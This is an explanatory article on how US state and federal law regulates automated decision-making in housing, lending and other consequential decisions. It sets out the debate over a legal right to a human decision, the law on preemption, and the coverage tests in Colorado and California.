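# Keeping consequential decisions under human control: state and federal regulation of automated decision-making in the United States

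## How automated decisions are made and how American law can reach them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide, or help decide, how an organization treats a particular person. Companies and public agencies in the United States use it when they hire, lend, rent, insure, treat patients, admit students and pay benefits. These are consequential decisions, meaning that they materially affect a person's access to something important. Newer statutes call the software automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, and each defines it a little differently. No single American law governs the subject. Some recent state laws address the software directly, older federal laws on credit, housing and employment apply regardless of the tool the decision-maker uses, and the Constitution adds requirements when the decision-maker is a government.

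### Where the person stands in the decision

For example, a woman applying for an apartment might fill in a form and pay a fee. The property manager sends her details to a screening company, whose software combines her credit history, eviction filings and criminal records into one score and produces a recommendation to decline. The manager, who has other applications to clear, reads only the recommendation and confirms it within seconds, and the applicant gets a refusal. The screening company is the developer, which supplies the system. The property manager is the deployer, which uses it to decide about people. The refusal is an adverse outcome.

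The applicant is invented, but most American landlords do use some form of screening technology. The share may be as high as 90 percent, according to Shelterforce (2025), a housing magazine drawing on the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In the landlord survey behind TechEquity's *Screened out of housing* (2024), almost two-thirds of respondents received reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Most landlords also get the underlying records, but those surveyed often relied more heavily on the score alone. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* notes that landlords sometimes receive only the score or recommendation.

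A product of this kind called SafeRent produced an 11-page report on Mary Louis, a security guard in Massachusetts, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. The report gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her application, without explaining how the software had calculated the score or what it meant. Louis had a low credit score and some card debt, but her landlord of 17 years said in a reference that she consistently paid on time. She sued for discrimination, and the company argued that it should not be liable because it only scored applicants and left the final decision to landlords. The judge let the discrimination claims go ahead, as Fortune (2024) reported, and SafeRent later settled, agreeing to leave its score off reports in certain cases, including those of applicants with housing vouchers. Responsibility for such decisions is hard to assign in general,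 because a developer can point to the landlord's final say and a manager who spent three seconds on the file can claim, with some justice, that the score determined the outcome.

A decision system can be used in three ways. In the first, the system decides alone. For example, the landlord sets a minimum score, and every applicant below it automatically gets a refusal that nobody has read. In the second, the system recommends and a person decides, so no refusal goes out until the manager clicks to confirm it. In the third, the system decides, and a person looks at the file only if the applicant asks.

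*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes such arrangements by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process stops, the person is a gate. If it continues and the person can only step in to change the result, the person is a switch. When the property manager goes on vacation, refusals pile up unsent if the manager is a gate, but keep going out if the manager is a switch. The difference can lie in small design choices that are easy to miss. A well-known scale of automation places a system that acts once a human approves next to one that gives a human a short time to veto, but only the first needs a human in order to act.

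On this test the manager in the rental case is a gate, since Baum and Laux count any mandatory sign-off as one, however routine it has become. A human therefore formally made the decision, but they add that a person in that position also needs the information, ability and authority to make it matter. Two people may click the same button when one has formed an independent view of the applicant and the other has relied only on the system's output. A landlord who receives only a score can hardly form an independent view.

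Lawyers therefore need to distinguish meaningful human review from nominal review, which the flow chart does not do. In meaningful review, a trained person looks at the evidence, does not default to the system's output and has authority to change the decision. Nominal review is approval by someone who does not examine the output or cannot realistically alter it. One cause of nominal review is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other available information shows it to be wrong. When review is nominal, the system's recommendation in practice becomes the decision. Review on request has a similar weakness, because the automated decision stands for every applicant who never asks.

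### Four legal techniques

Lawmakers have four main techniques for changing what happens to the rental applicant, and they can combine them.

Laws can reserve the decision to a human, so the manager would have to judge the application and could not let the score settle it. They can let people opt out of automation, so the applicant could tell the landlord beforehand to have a person assess her without the software. They can give a right to human review afterwards, so she could have someone with power to reverse the refusal look at her file again, this time with her old landlord's reference in it. Or they can require notice and reasons, so the landlord would have to tell her that software was scoring her and, after the refusal, what part the score played.

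The first three are what people usually mean by a right to a human decision. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, finds that the right takes the form of a ban, an opt-out or an appeal in existing laws, and *The right to human decision* sorts proposals the same way. The second paper also warns that the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear and will blur further as people and systems decide together.

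The techniques differ in what the applicant must know or do. A reserved decision protects her even if she has never heard of screening software, though the three-second click will satisfy the requirement unless the law also defines what counts as review. To use an opt-out, she must know about the software in time and trust that she will not lose the apartment by choosing the slower route. Review on appeal is cheaper for the landlord, who needs a person's time only for contested refusals, but by then somebody else may have signed the lease. Notice and reasons do not reverse a refusal, but the opt-out and the appeal both depend on them. An applicant cannot contest a score she does not know exists, and an explanation may reveal that the eviction on her record belongs to someone with a similar name.

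### From a French ban to American state law

The outright ban came first. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) traces it to France in the 1970s, where a news report exposed SAFARI, a government plan to link all the state's records on each citizen through a single identifier. The scandal led to a data protection law in 1978. The government's draft had barred courts and public agencies from basing a decision that assessed human behavior solely on automated processing. Parliament extended the rule to private decisions, which would have included a landlord's. It also barred courts from using automated personality profiles as a basis for judgment, even alongside other evidence.

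The French legislators were looking partly at the United States. In their parliamentary report, they mentioned American "crime coefficients" and worried that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that officials would flee from responsibility "in the face of the computer". They conceded that human decisions are fallible too. They were mostly anticipating problems, since few such systems existed.

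The European Union took up the idea in its Data Protection Directive of 1995. The European Commission had first proposed a ban without exceptions, but the European Parliament and the Council added some. In explaining its revised draft, the Commission described automation bias, warning that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a machine's result because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". Member states implemented the rule in different ways. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) reports that Belgium wrote a prohibition and Sweden an opt-out, and that authorities seldom enforced the rule.

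Its successor is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that other laws authorize. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still give the person a right of review, which includes at least human intervention and the chance to contest the outcome. European regulators do not count approval without real scrutiny as human involvement, so on their reading the rule would still cover the rental case despite the manager's click.

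American states came to the idea later, mostly through consumer law. Shany notes that several state consumer privacy statutes contain a version of the right. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force, endorsed opting out in favor of a human alternative. The most detailed state rules start in Colorado and California on January 1, 2027. Colorado had passed a broader AI act in 2024 but replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that both states' rules cover housing. California requires businesses, with exceptions, to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, while Colorado focuses on what a person can demand after an adverse outcome. Both states let companies automate rather than copying the French ban, and they leave it largely to the individual to object, so notice matters more than it did in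 the European original.

### Who may make the rules, and whose rule prevails

State legislatures could write these laws without federal permission. The Congressional Research Service's *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (2023) describes a system of dual sovereignty, in which the federal and state governments each have their own authority. States hold the police power, a general power to govern, including for public health, safety and welfare. Congress has no such general power and can act only under a specific grant in the Constitution. For business regulation, that grant is usually the power over interstate commerce, which easily covers a screening company selling scores nationwide, so both Congress and the states can regulate the rental case.

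When federal and state law conflict, the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law prevail. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, describes its forms. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law. Implied preemption includes conflict preemption, which applies when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, if a federal statute forbade landlords to disclose an applicant's score and a state law required them to disclose it, the state law would be preempted even if the federal statute did not mention state law. Courts also recognize field preemption, which applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that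 states have no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety.

How far states can regulate depends largely on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets a floor, so a state law is not inconsistent with it merely because the state law gives consumers greater protection. A ceiling forbids states to require more than federal law does. Congress often creates one by barring state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court applies those words as written. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down California slaughterhouse rules under such a clause even though slaughterhouses could have complied with both the state and federal rules.

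A federal statute might require only that landlords tell applicants about screening software. If that requirement is a floor, a state can add a right to human review. If it is a ceiling worded like the Federal Meat Inspection Act, which bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" federal ones, it preempts the state's right to review, even though landlords could easily comply with both.

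A statute's wording does not always settle whether federal law displaces state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a car safety statute's express preemption clause did not cover injured people's state-law claims, but that federal law displaced those claims by implication. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers, but Adkins and his co-authors show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. In 2016 the Court suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute expressly preempts state law, and lower courts have since disagreed about how broadly to read that suggestion.

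These doctrines are now in use. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026) reports that the order also authorized withholding federal funds from states that do not comply. The order instructs federal agencies but does not by itself override state statutes.

At each level of government, legislatures pass statutes and agencies fill in the detail through regulations, which is how California got its rules on automated decisions. Attorneys general bring cases on the public's behalf, and some also write rules. Colorado's attorney general must clarify by January 1, 2027, what deployers have to disclose after an adverse outcome, according to *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the act. Courts interpret the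 statutes and rules and decide whether federal law has displaced state law.

Legislatures also choose whether to create a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue. Mary Louis could sue because housing discrimination law provides one. Colorado's new act does not, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that only the attorney general can enforce it. A rental applicant in Denver whose landlord ignored her request for human review could complain to the attorney general's office, but she could not sue under the act. States keep some freedom over remedies even where federal law limits the duties they can impose. The Supreme Court has held that a state may let people sue for damages over a duty that matches the federal one, even where federal law gives them no such claim.

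## Arguments for and against a legal right to a human decision

A state that gives rental applicants a right to a human decision assumes that a person adds something the software lacks. Supporters of the right disagree about what that is. Some expect a person to catch mistakes. Others object to machines judging people, however well they do it, or want a person to be accountable for the outcome. The first reason weakens as AI improves, but the other two would apply even if the software never made mistakes.

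Aziz Huq, a Chicago law professor, makes the fullest case against the right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers only government, which can take away a person's liberty or basic income, and only decisions it makes in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare eligibility. Huq points out that people already choose the data that train the software, the outcome it predicts and the cut-off for refusal, so every existing system has some human involvement. The right therefore adds something only if a person exercises judgment after the software has classified somebody. He examines the possible grounds for such a right (accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and effects on society at large) and concludes that none of them supports it in general.

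### Whether people make fewer mistakes

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq retells the case because it strongly supports human review, since Taylor had information that would have corrected the result and needed a person to give it to.

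He answers that the law does not guarantee anyone a correct decision. The reasonable-doubt standard in criminal trials allows some wrongful convictions, and the Supreme Court has judged the accuracy of a procedure over many cases. On that view, Taylor's story alone cannot show whether human review would reduce errors overall, because review would add some errors as well as remove others, and both would have to be counted.

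Suppose an agency's software refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them wrongly, and everyone appeals. A reviewer who reverses 70 of the wrongful refusals and a tenth of the 900 correct ones fixes 70 errors but makes 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 120. To reduce the total, the reviewer would have to wrongly reverse fewer than 70 of the 900 correct refusals (just under 8 percent). But this count gives wrongful refusals and wrongful grants equal weight. If a wrongful refusal is twice as bad, the same reviewer has cut the harm from 200 to 150. How to weigh the two is a moral question, and Huq would insist that wrongful grants have victims too, such as the needy applicant who misses out or the person whom a released defendant attacks.

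Not everyone appeals. Huq expects wealth, education and class to predict who does, so undeserving applicants will appeal alongside deserving ones, and the reviewer will have no easy way to tell them apart. He doubts that limiting appeals to people who narrowly missed the cut-off would help. He would prefer to correct the data for everyone, since fixing one file leaves a faulty system running. That is fair, but agencies often learn about faults from complaints, and Huq allows that individual reviews may have some use in diagnosing them.

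Much of the early evidence on accuracy came from bail decisions. Judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York City cases to make that prediction and compared it with the judges.

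Researchers could not directly compare the algorithm's decisions with judges' decisions, because when a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have offended. Researchers also cannot assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with similar files, because judges see things in the courtroom that the files leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using two features of the courts: cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was known, and simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest until as many were jailed as under a stricter judge. They could then compare the results with the stricter judge's.

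In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. The 2017 working paper reports similar results in a national dataset and suggests that judges treat noise as signal.

In a later study of 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, Courthouse News reported. He stressed that replacing them would not necessarily be an improvement, because that depends on what the justice system is meant to achieve. A research algorithm's good performance is also little evidence that the commercial tools available to courts work well. American courts have used one such tool, COMPAS, for more than a million defendants, but *Psychological AI* reports that it predicts no more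 accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

The machines have since become much better. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80 and 47 percent. The study did not include specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese press report. The report also attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models, so the gap may well widen as those models advance.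 Because the cases were simulated, the study did not establish what happens to patients, but a hospital study is planned, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

For predictions that can be checked later, it has become hard to defend a right to a human decision by arguing that a person working alone will be more accurate than a machine. It is a separate question whether a person who reviews the machine's output improves on it.

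Both studies could check decisions against a known outcome, either whether the diagnosis was correct or whether a released defendant offended. Neither shows how much risk of crime justifies jailing a person whom no court has convicted, or whether an insurer should pay for a treatment that gives a dying patient two more months. Even how to distribute errors fairly is a contested value judgment. Huq notes that the common measures of false alarms cannot all be equal across groups at once. If the records show one group reoffending more often, a score that means the same risk for everyone will generally flag more people in that group who would not reoffend, so somebody has to choose which inequality to accept. Huq would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical component and those where nobody can define the outcome to predict, such as a teacher's contribution to a class.

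### Reasons and the individual case

People who lose an apartment or a benefit usually want to know why, in terms they can understand and dispute. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, argues that opaque systems make decisions look arbitrary to the people affected and violations harder to detect. Huq replies that governments often act without giving reasons. Police officers stop people on the street and the Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, usually without explanation. He also argues that a decision system has reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal.

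Those are reasons for having the system, but the applicant wants to know why she was refused. A court that declines an appeal also leaves in place a decision that another court has normally explained. Still, the demand for reasons supports a duty to explain more directly than it supports requiring a human to decide. Software can already write a fluent explanation of a refusal, and if developers can show that such explanations match what actually determined the outcome, this argument for a human decision will be much weaker.

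A related complaint is that software judges people by the records of others who resemble them. Shany connects this with dignity, since people want to be treated as individuals rather than stereotypes. But people also generalize when they judge, and a programmer can give software as many facts about the individual as a caseworker has. Huq narrows the complaint with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90 percent of the time. Its owner can reasonably bet, while out, that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a different kind of evidence, because she would have seen red if the screen had been red.

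Evidence about how similar people behaved is good enough for predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay, but blame is different. An agency that accuses a claimant of fraud because her file resembles those of past fraudsters would have accused her whether or not she had lied. Huq thinks this matters mainly to the state, because punishment based on such evidence will not deter. An honest claimant would surely say it matters to her as well. Her objection does not depend on the system's overall error rate, but she needs evidence about her own conduct, which a human accuser might also lack.

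Huq adds that a hearing achieves little when the law has fixed the relevant facts in advance. A sympathetic story may decide the case if a benefit depends on "good cause", but not if it depends on income below a set figure. The distinction is useful, but people also need to correct factual errors under fixed rules, such as an income that an official recorded wrongly. Huq was also writing before language models could process an applicant's account in ordinary words. Software that could read the old landlord's reference and weigh it sensibly would meet part of the demand for individual attention.

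### Dignity and mercy

Shany's broader dignity argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate machine. He suggests that an applicant may have a claim not to be subject to software simply because it feels no empathy and cannot relate to her as a fellow human being. Eggert (2024), in *On the "Right to a Human Decision"*, discusses a narrower version, the desire for a judge who can grasp and explain moral reasons. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, the philosopher John Tasioulas doubts that even a machine with better results could offer the reciprocity and solidarity possible when humans judge each other.

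Huq distrusts the word "dignity", which Supreme Court justices alone have used in five senses. He also questions whether people feel more respected when a human decides. A welfare claimant has to describe her failings to a hurried stranger who has power over her and may dislike her, and an impersonal system might spare her that. Cary Coglianese, who directs a program on regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly notes in *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) that eBay customers who have used the company's automated dispute tool are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

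These examples show that people differ, which is a reason to prefer an opt-out to a ban. An opt-out lets claimants use a machine if they find it less humiliating, or ask for a person if they prefer one. The dignity argument does not support nominal review, since a manager who clicks within three seconds has not treated the applicant as a person. Huq also suggests that our children may find automated judgment ordinary, which is harder to answer. If he is right, the dignity argument could weaken as people get used to automated decisions, even though it never depended on accuracy.

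Some people accept that a decision is correct and still hope for an exception. For example, a tenant may owe the debt on her record because her child was ill. Huq regards mercy as a poor basis for a right because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. But people can have a right to ask for mercy even if they have no right to receive it. A prisoner cannot insist on a pardon but can petition for one, provided that somebody has the power to grant it. An organization could program exceptions for illness, but that would turn mercy into another rule, and a tenant whose misfortune was not on the list would still have no way to ask for an exception.

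### Accountability and democratic authority

When several companies build and run a system that behaves unpredictably, an injured person may be unable to find anyone responsible. Shany fears this will erode the right to a remedy. Having a person make the decision does not necessarily help. In the SafeRent case, the developer argued in its defense that the landlord had the final say.

Lawmakers could instead hold the companies liable whether a person or a program made the decision. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl points out that existing law, including discrimination law, still applies when a system decides. Liability may get the applicant compensation, but it does not give her somebody who will defend the refusal to her and can change it. Having such a person is closer to the answerability Tasioulas has in mind. Better software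 does not provide that person, though an organization could appoint one to answer for its software's decisions.

For government decisions, the argument also concerns who holds public power. Voters can remove a mayor, and a mayor can usually discipline an official, but voters do not elect software vendors. Eggert considers whether a right to a human decision helps people exercise democratic values, and Shany finds that lawmakers have cited concern about democratic legitimacy as one reason for the right. Huq concedes part of the argument, accepting that human deciders slow the use of state power, while automation makes it cheaper. Huq also accepts that human deciders keep the law's criteria open to revision and leave some authority with people other than those who write the rules.

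He doubts that an individual right is the way to secure these benefits. Scattered people have little leverage over a state or a large company, and he has learned from half a century of procedural rights for criminal defendants how easily the state finds other ways to get what it wants. A legislature may also control a published formula more closely than a thousand caseworkers. Supporters would do better to seek a different remedy. If the aim is public control, a claimant should not be able to waive it for convenience, and a law that reserves the decision to an accountable official fits better than an opt-out. The argument does not apply to private landlords, who do not answer to voters whether or not they use software.

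Democratic control can also make decisions worse, and its supporters have to accept that it sometimes will. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Huq reports that the human method that replaced it had a far lower success rate.

### Cost, delay and human failings

Human review is expensive because it takes staff time. Suppose a housing agency handles 100,000 applications a year and a person spends 15 minutes on each. The work would take 25,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time staff. If only the 2 percent of applicants who asked for human review received it, the work would take 500 hours. A right that people must invoke is therefore much cheaper than a ban on fully automated decisions. Huq cites Judge Henry Friendly's observation that procedure uses up limited resources, so at some point another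 safeguard costs more than it is worth. Reviewing individual files also leaves staff less time to test the whole system. A company operating nationally may also face a different version of the duty in each state.

Delay hurts applicants. Coglianese notes that some people already wait years for an administrative decision and then get perfunctory treatment. Someone who needs a benefit to pay this month's rent might reasonably prefer a fast automated decision to a slow human one, particularly if she can appeal.

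Human decision-makers also disagree with each other. The Supreme Court had treated the federal sentencing guidelines as binding, but in 2005 it made them advisory. Huq regards the guidelines as a very simple algorithm and the change as a test of adding human judgment to it. Disparities between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could get a sentence six months longer. Some researchers also found wider racial disparities after controlling for differences between offenders and crimes. Huq admits that whether a disparity is wrong depends on the purpose of punishment.

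Bail decisions give another reason to doubt that a human decision is the fair alternative. In the data that Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to set monetary bail for Black defendants than for white ones, though such a gap can have causes other than prejudice.

Software that learns from such decisions can learn the prejudice too. Coglianese argues that programmers can, at least in principle, correct this bias mathematically, whereas human bias is very hard to remove. One correction would then apply to every case, but so does one mistake. A prejudiced landlord turns away the people who apply to him, but a faulty score that thousands of landlords buy can lead to an applicant's rejection at many buildings. Inconsistency among humans at least gives her a chance that the next landlord will decide differently.

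### What might replace or reinforce the right

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, a government agency could not rely on flawed training data, and its system would have to meet the industry's common performance standards. The system would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality, and people could enforce these requirements in court. Audits and testing would provide most of the protection that supporters of a right to a human decision expect from individual review. He acknowledges that many systems now in government use are badly flawed, so the new right would require many changes.

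Under the proposal, a refused applicant would struggle to show that the system is badly calibrated, because she cannot see its error rate across thousands of other applicants. The right would do little for her unless somebody audited the system and let her see the results. Huq also designed the right for decisions by the state, and a private landlord has less reason than the state to care about the good tenants his software turns away.

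Coglianese generalizes this idea to a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He treats human judgment as another algorithm, with faults that deserve the same scrutiny, but makes exceptions for fundamental value choices and unique circumstances. He thinks people may eventually demand machine decisions as a right. Shany describes a similar claim under existing human rights law, where the right to the highest attainable standard of health might entitle a patient to AI that outperforms her doctor. Microsoft's results make that claim much less speculative than it was when Coglianese wrote. But the parties to a contested decision often want to measure "better" differently. A landlord wants a screening tool that minimizes unpaid rent, while an applicant wants one that does not refuse people who would have paid.

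In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision* (2023), Shany thinks that a new human right is emerging and compares it with earlier candidates that won recognition. A human right belongs to everyone, nobody can lose it, and states must protect it, including against companies. Its advocates also need moral claims, an analysis showing that the right would do more good than harm, and broad political support. Shany finds evidence for most of this. Lawmakers have cited arbitrariness, discrimination and the inability to participate, and versions of the right appear in European law, a Chinese statute and an African Union treaty. *The right to human decision* counts endorsements from political entities governing most of the world's population.

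This list is better evidence that governments favor the right than that the right is justified. Huq could accept every item on it and still think governments adopted the right for bad reasons. Governments can also withdraw their recognition. Shany's 2025 paper describes the White House's Blueprint as abandoned, and according to Adams-Prassl in Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, Britain no longer has a general right to a human decision as of January 2026.

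Adams-Prassl himself concludes, in a 2026 paper also called *The Right to a Human Decision*, that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. His 2025 outline gives some of the reasons. Europe's single rule covers consumer finance, health care, public services and employment, and a rule that broad is bound to be either too abstract to apply consistently or too detailed to suit every setting. European courts and regulators have contradicted each other even on when a decision counts as solely automated. Human intervention can also make a decision worse.

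Adams-Prassl still wants to protect human agency, and would ban automating particular decisions, such as firing a worker. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work already requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a gig worker's account. For other decisions, he proposes human involvement before, after and above "the loop", meaning the decision process. In the rental case, tenants could have a say beforehand in which records the screening company uses, the refused applicant could challenge her result afterwards, and somebody would regularly review the pattern of refusals across all the buildings. He keeps the individual challenge that Huq would give up, but no longer relies on it to find faults in the system as a whole.

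## What counts as an automated decision

The property manager in the rental example confirmed the software's recommendation within seconds. If that click takes the decision outside the law, the refused applicant can't demand anything under it. Every protection has a trigger, a definition of the technology or decisions it covers, and the wording of the trigger determines how much a human's involvement matters. In California, coverage depends on what the human did, and in Colorado it depends on how the software's output affected the result. Europe's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, though "solely" is harder to interpret than it looks.

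### The wording of the tests

California's rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that, for human involvement, a reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyze it alongside anything else relevant to the case, and have the power to decide differently based on that analysis. If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules do not cover the decision. The property manager read only the recommendation and so does not meet them.

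Colorado's definition is wider. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology whose output someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Duties follow only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that it is a "non-de minimis" (more than minor) factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring people or narrowing the options. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, points out that this test does not address the human's role. A manager who reads the whole file but gives the score real weight is therefore covered by Colorado's rules but not by California's. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected that Colorado's threshold is significantly lower than California's and asked the state to tighten it.

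Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, it would not apply if a bank clerk contributed a single click. The EU Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the bureau described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the lending decisions. SafeRent similarly argued that landlords made the rental decisions.

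The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time. The judges were concerned that applicants would otherwise have nobody to ask about the score, since the bureau would claim to have decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score was reached. They did not say how strong the reliance must be. The case involved a score that one company sold to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to software that an employer builds and runs itself.

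### Fields, size thresholds and exclusions

California and Colorado both cover financial and lending services, housing, education, employment and health care. Colorado also covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits. California's employment rules extend to independent contractors, whereas Colorado's act requires an actual or possible employer-employee relationship.

The states also differ on which outcomes their rules cover. California's rules apply to the provision or denial of a service. Colorado's also apply to prices and terms that are reasonably likely to materially limit someone's access. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft filed in August 2026, gives the example of a landlord whose software sets a security deposit at $2,500 when other tenants paid as little as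 $1,500 for an apartment of the same size. California's rules probably would not apply, because the tenant got the apartment. The draft also treats a bank's decision to send a credit card debt to collections as a consequential decision.

California's rules apply only to businesses covered by its privacy act. A company is covered if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. (The state had not published the exact revenue figure for 2027 when Zweifel-Keegan wrote in November.) Colorado has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. A landlord with a dozen apartments in Denver who buys screening scores is subject to Colorado's act, while a similar landlord in Fresno is probably too small for California's rules.

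Both states cover less than their lists of fields suggest. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's act covers some data that California exempts. California's privacy act exempts, for example, financial data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and much of the use of consumer reports that the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. Many lending decisions, and perhaps much tenant screening, may therefore fall outside California's rules.

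Colorado also has large gaps in insurance and health care. Insurers subject to an existing state law on algorithms and outside consumer data count as complying with the new act in their insurance business. The act also exempts most uses of software by organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including most hospitals and health plans. These organizations still have duties when software influences employment decisions or determines who gets financial help with a bill, and they must give patients a general notice that they use such technology. But the act will usually do little for a patient whose health plan uses software to refuse a treatment.

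Colorado also excludes certain activities: advertising, search, content moderation, routine scheduling, cybersecurity and anti-money-laundering controls. It likewise excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, including identity checks. The fraud exclusion could matter a great deal to a customer whose bank freezes her account because software flags her transactions as suspicious.

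The act excludes ordinary tools such as calculators and databases. It also excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning. General chatbots that give consumers information are excluded only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and a use policy forbids using them that way. A landlord who pastes twenty applications into a chatbot and asks which tenant to choose probably cannot rely on that exclusion, because the landlord intends to use the chatbot for a consequential decision.

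### Colorado's presumption of material influence

It is often hard to tell whether a score affected a decision, because the person who made the decision may not know. The act lets Colorado's attorney general address this with presumptions. In August, the office used the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) to ask for comments on two possible standards.

Under the stricter standard, an output would be a minor factor only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental", however much weight other factors carried. Under the looser standard, an output would be minor unless it was a substantial factor, and it might be minor if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. Suppose a landlord gives income half the weight in a decision, references 35 percent and a software score 15 percent. In a close case, the score can decide who gets the apartment.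 The stricter standard would cover this use of the score, but under the looser one the landlord could argue that the score was minor because income and references played a significantly larger role.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, says the department's interim draft of October 6, 2026, adopted the looser standard. That is a generous reading of "non-de minimis", which ordinarily means only "more than trivial".

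The interim draft presumes material influence when an output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The deployer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision followed a hard cut-off the deployer applies consistently, by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial other information, or by producing other evidence from the time of the decision. In August, under the looser standard, the department had said that an independent reviewer needed authority to make the decision and enough knowledge of the subject to understand the information, and that the information had to support the outcome.

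The Chamber supports the looser standard but objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same answer as the software on independent grounds, so in the Chamber's view the rule penalizes accuracy.

Arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a recruiter and a program each give the right yes-or-no answer for 90 percent of applicants, and the recruiter sees the program's answer but ignores it. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82 percent of applicants, because both will be right about 81 percent and both will be wrong about 1 percent. If each is right 95 percent of the time, they will agree on 90.5 percent. The presumption would arise in all those cases, although the program influenced none of them, and it would arise more often as the recruiter and the program became more accurate.

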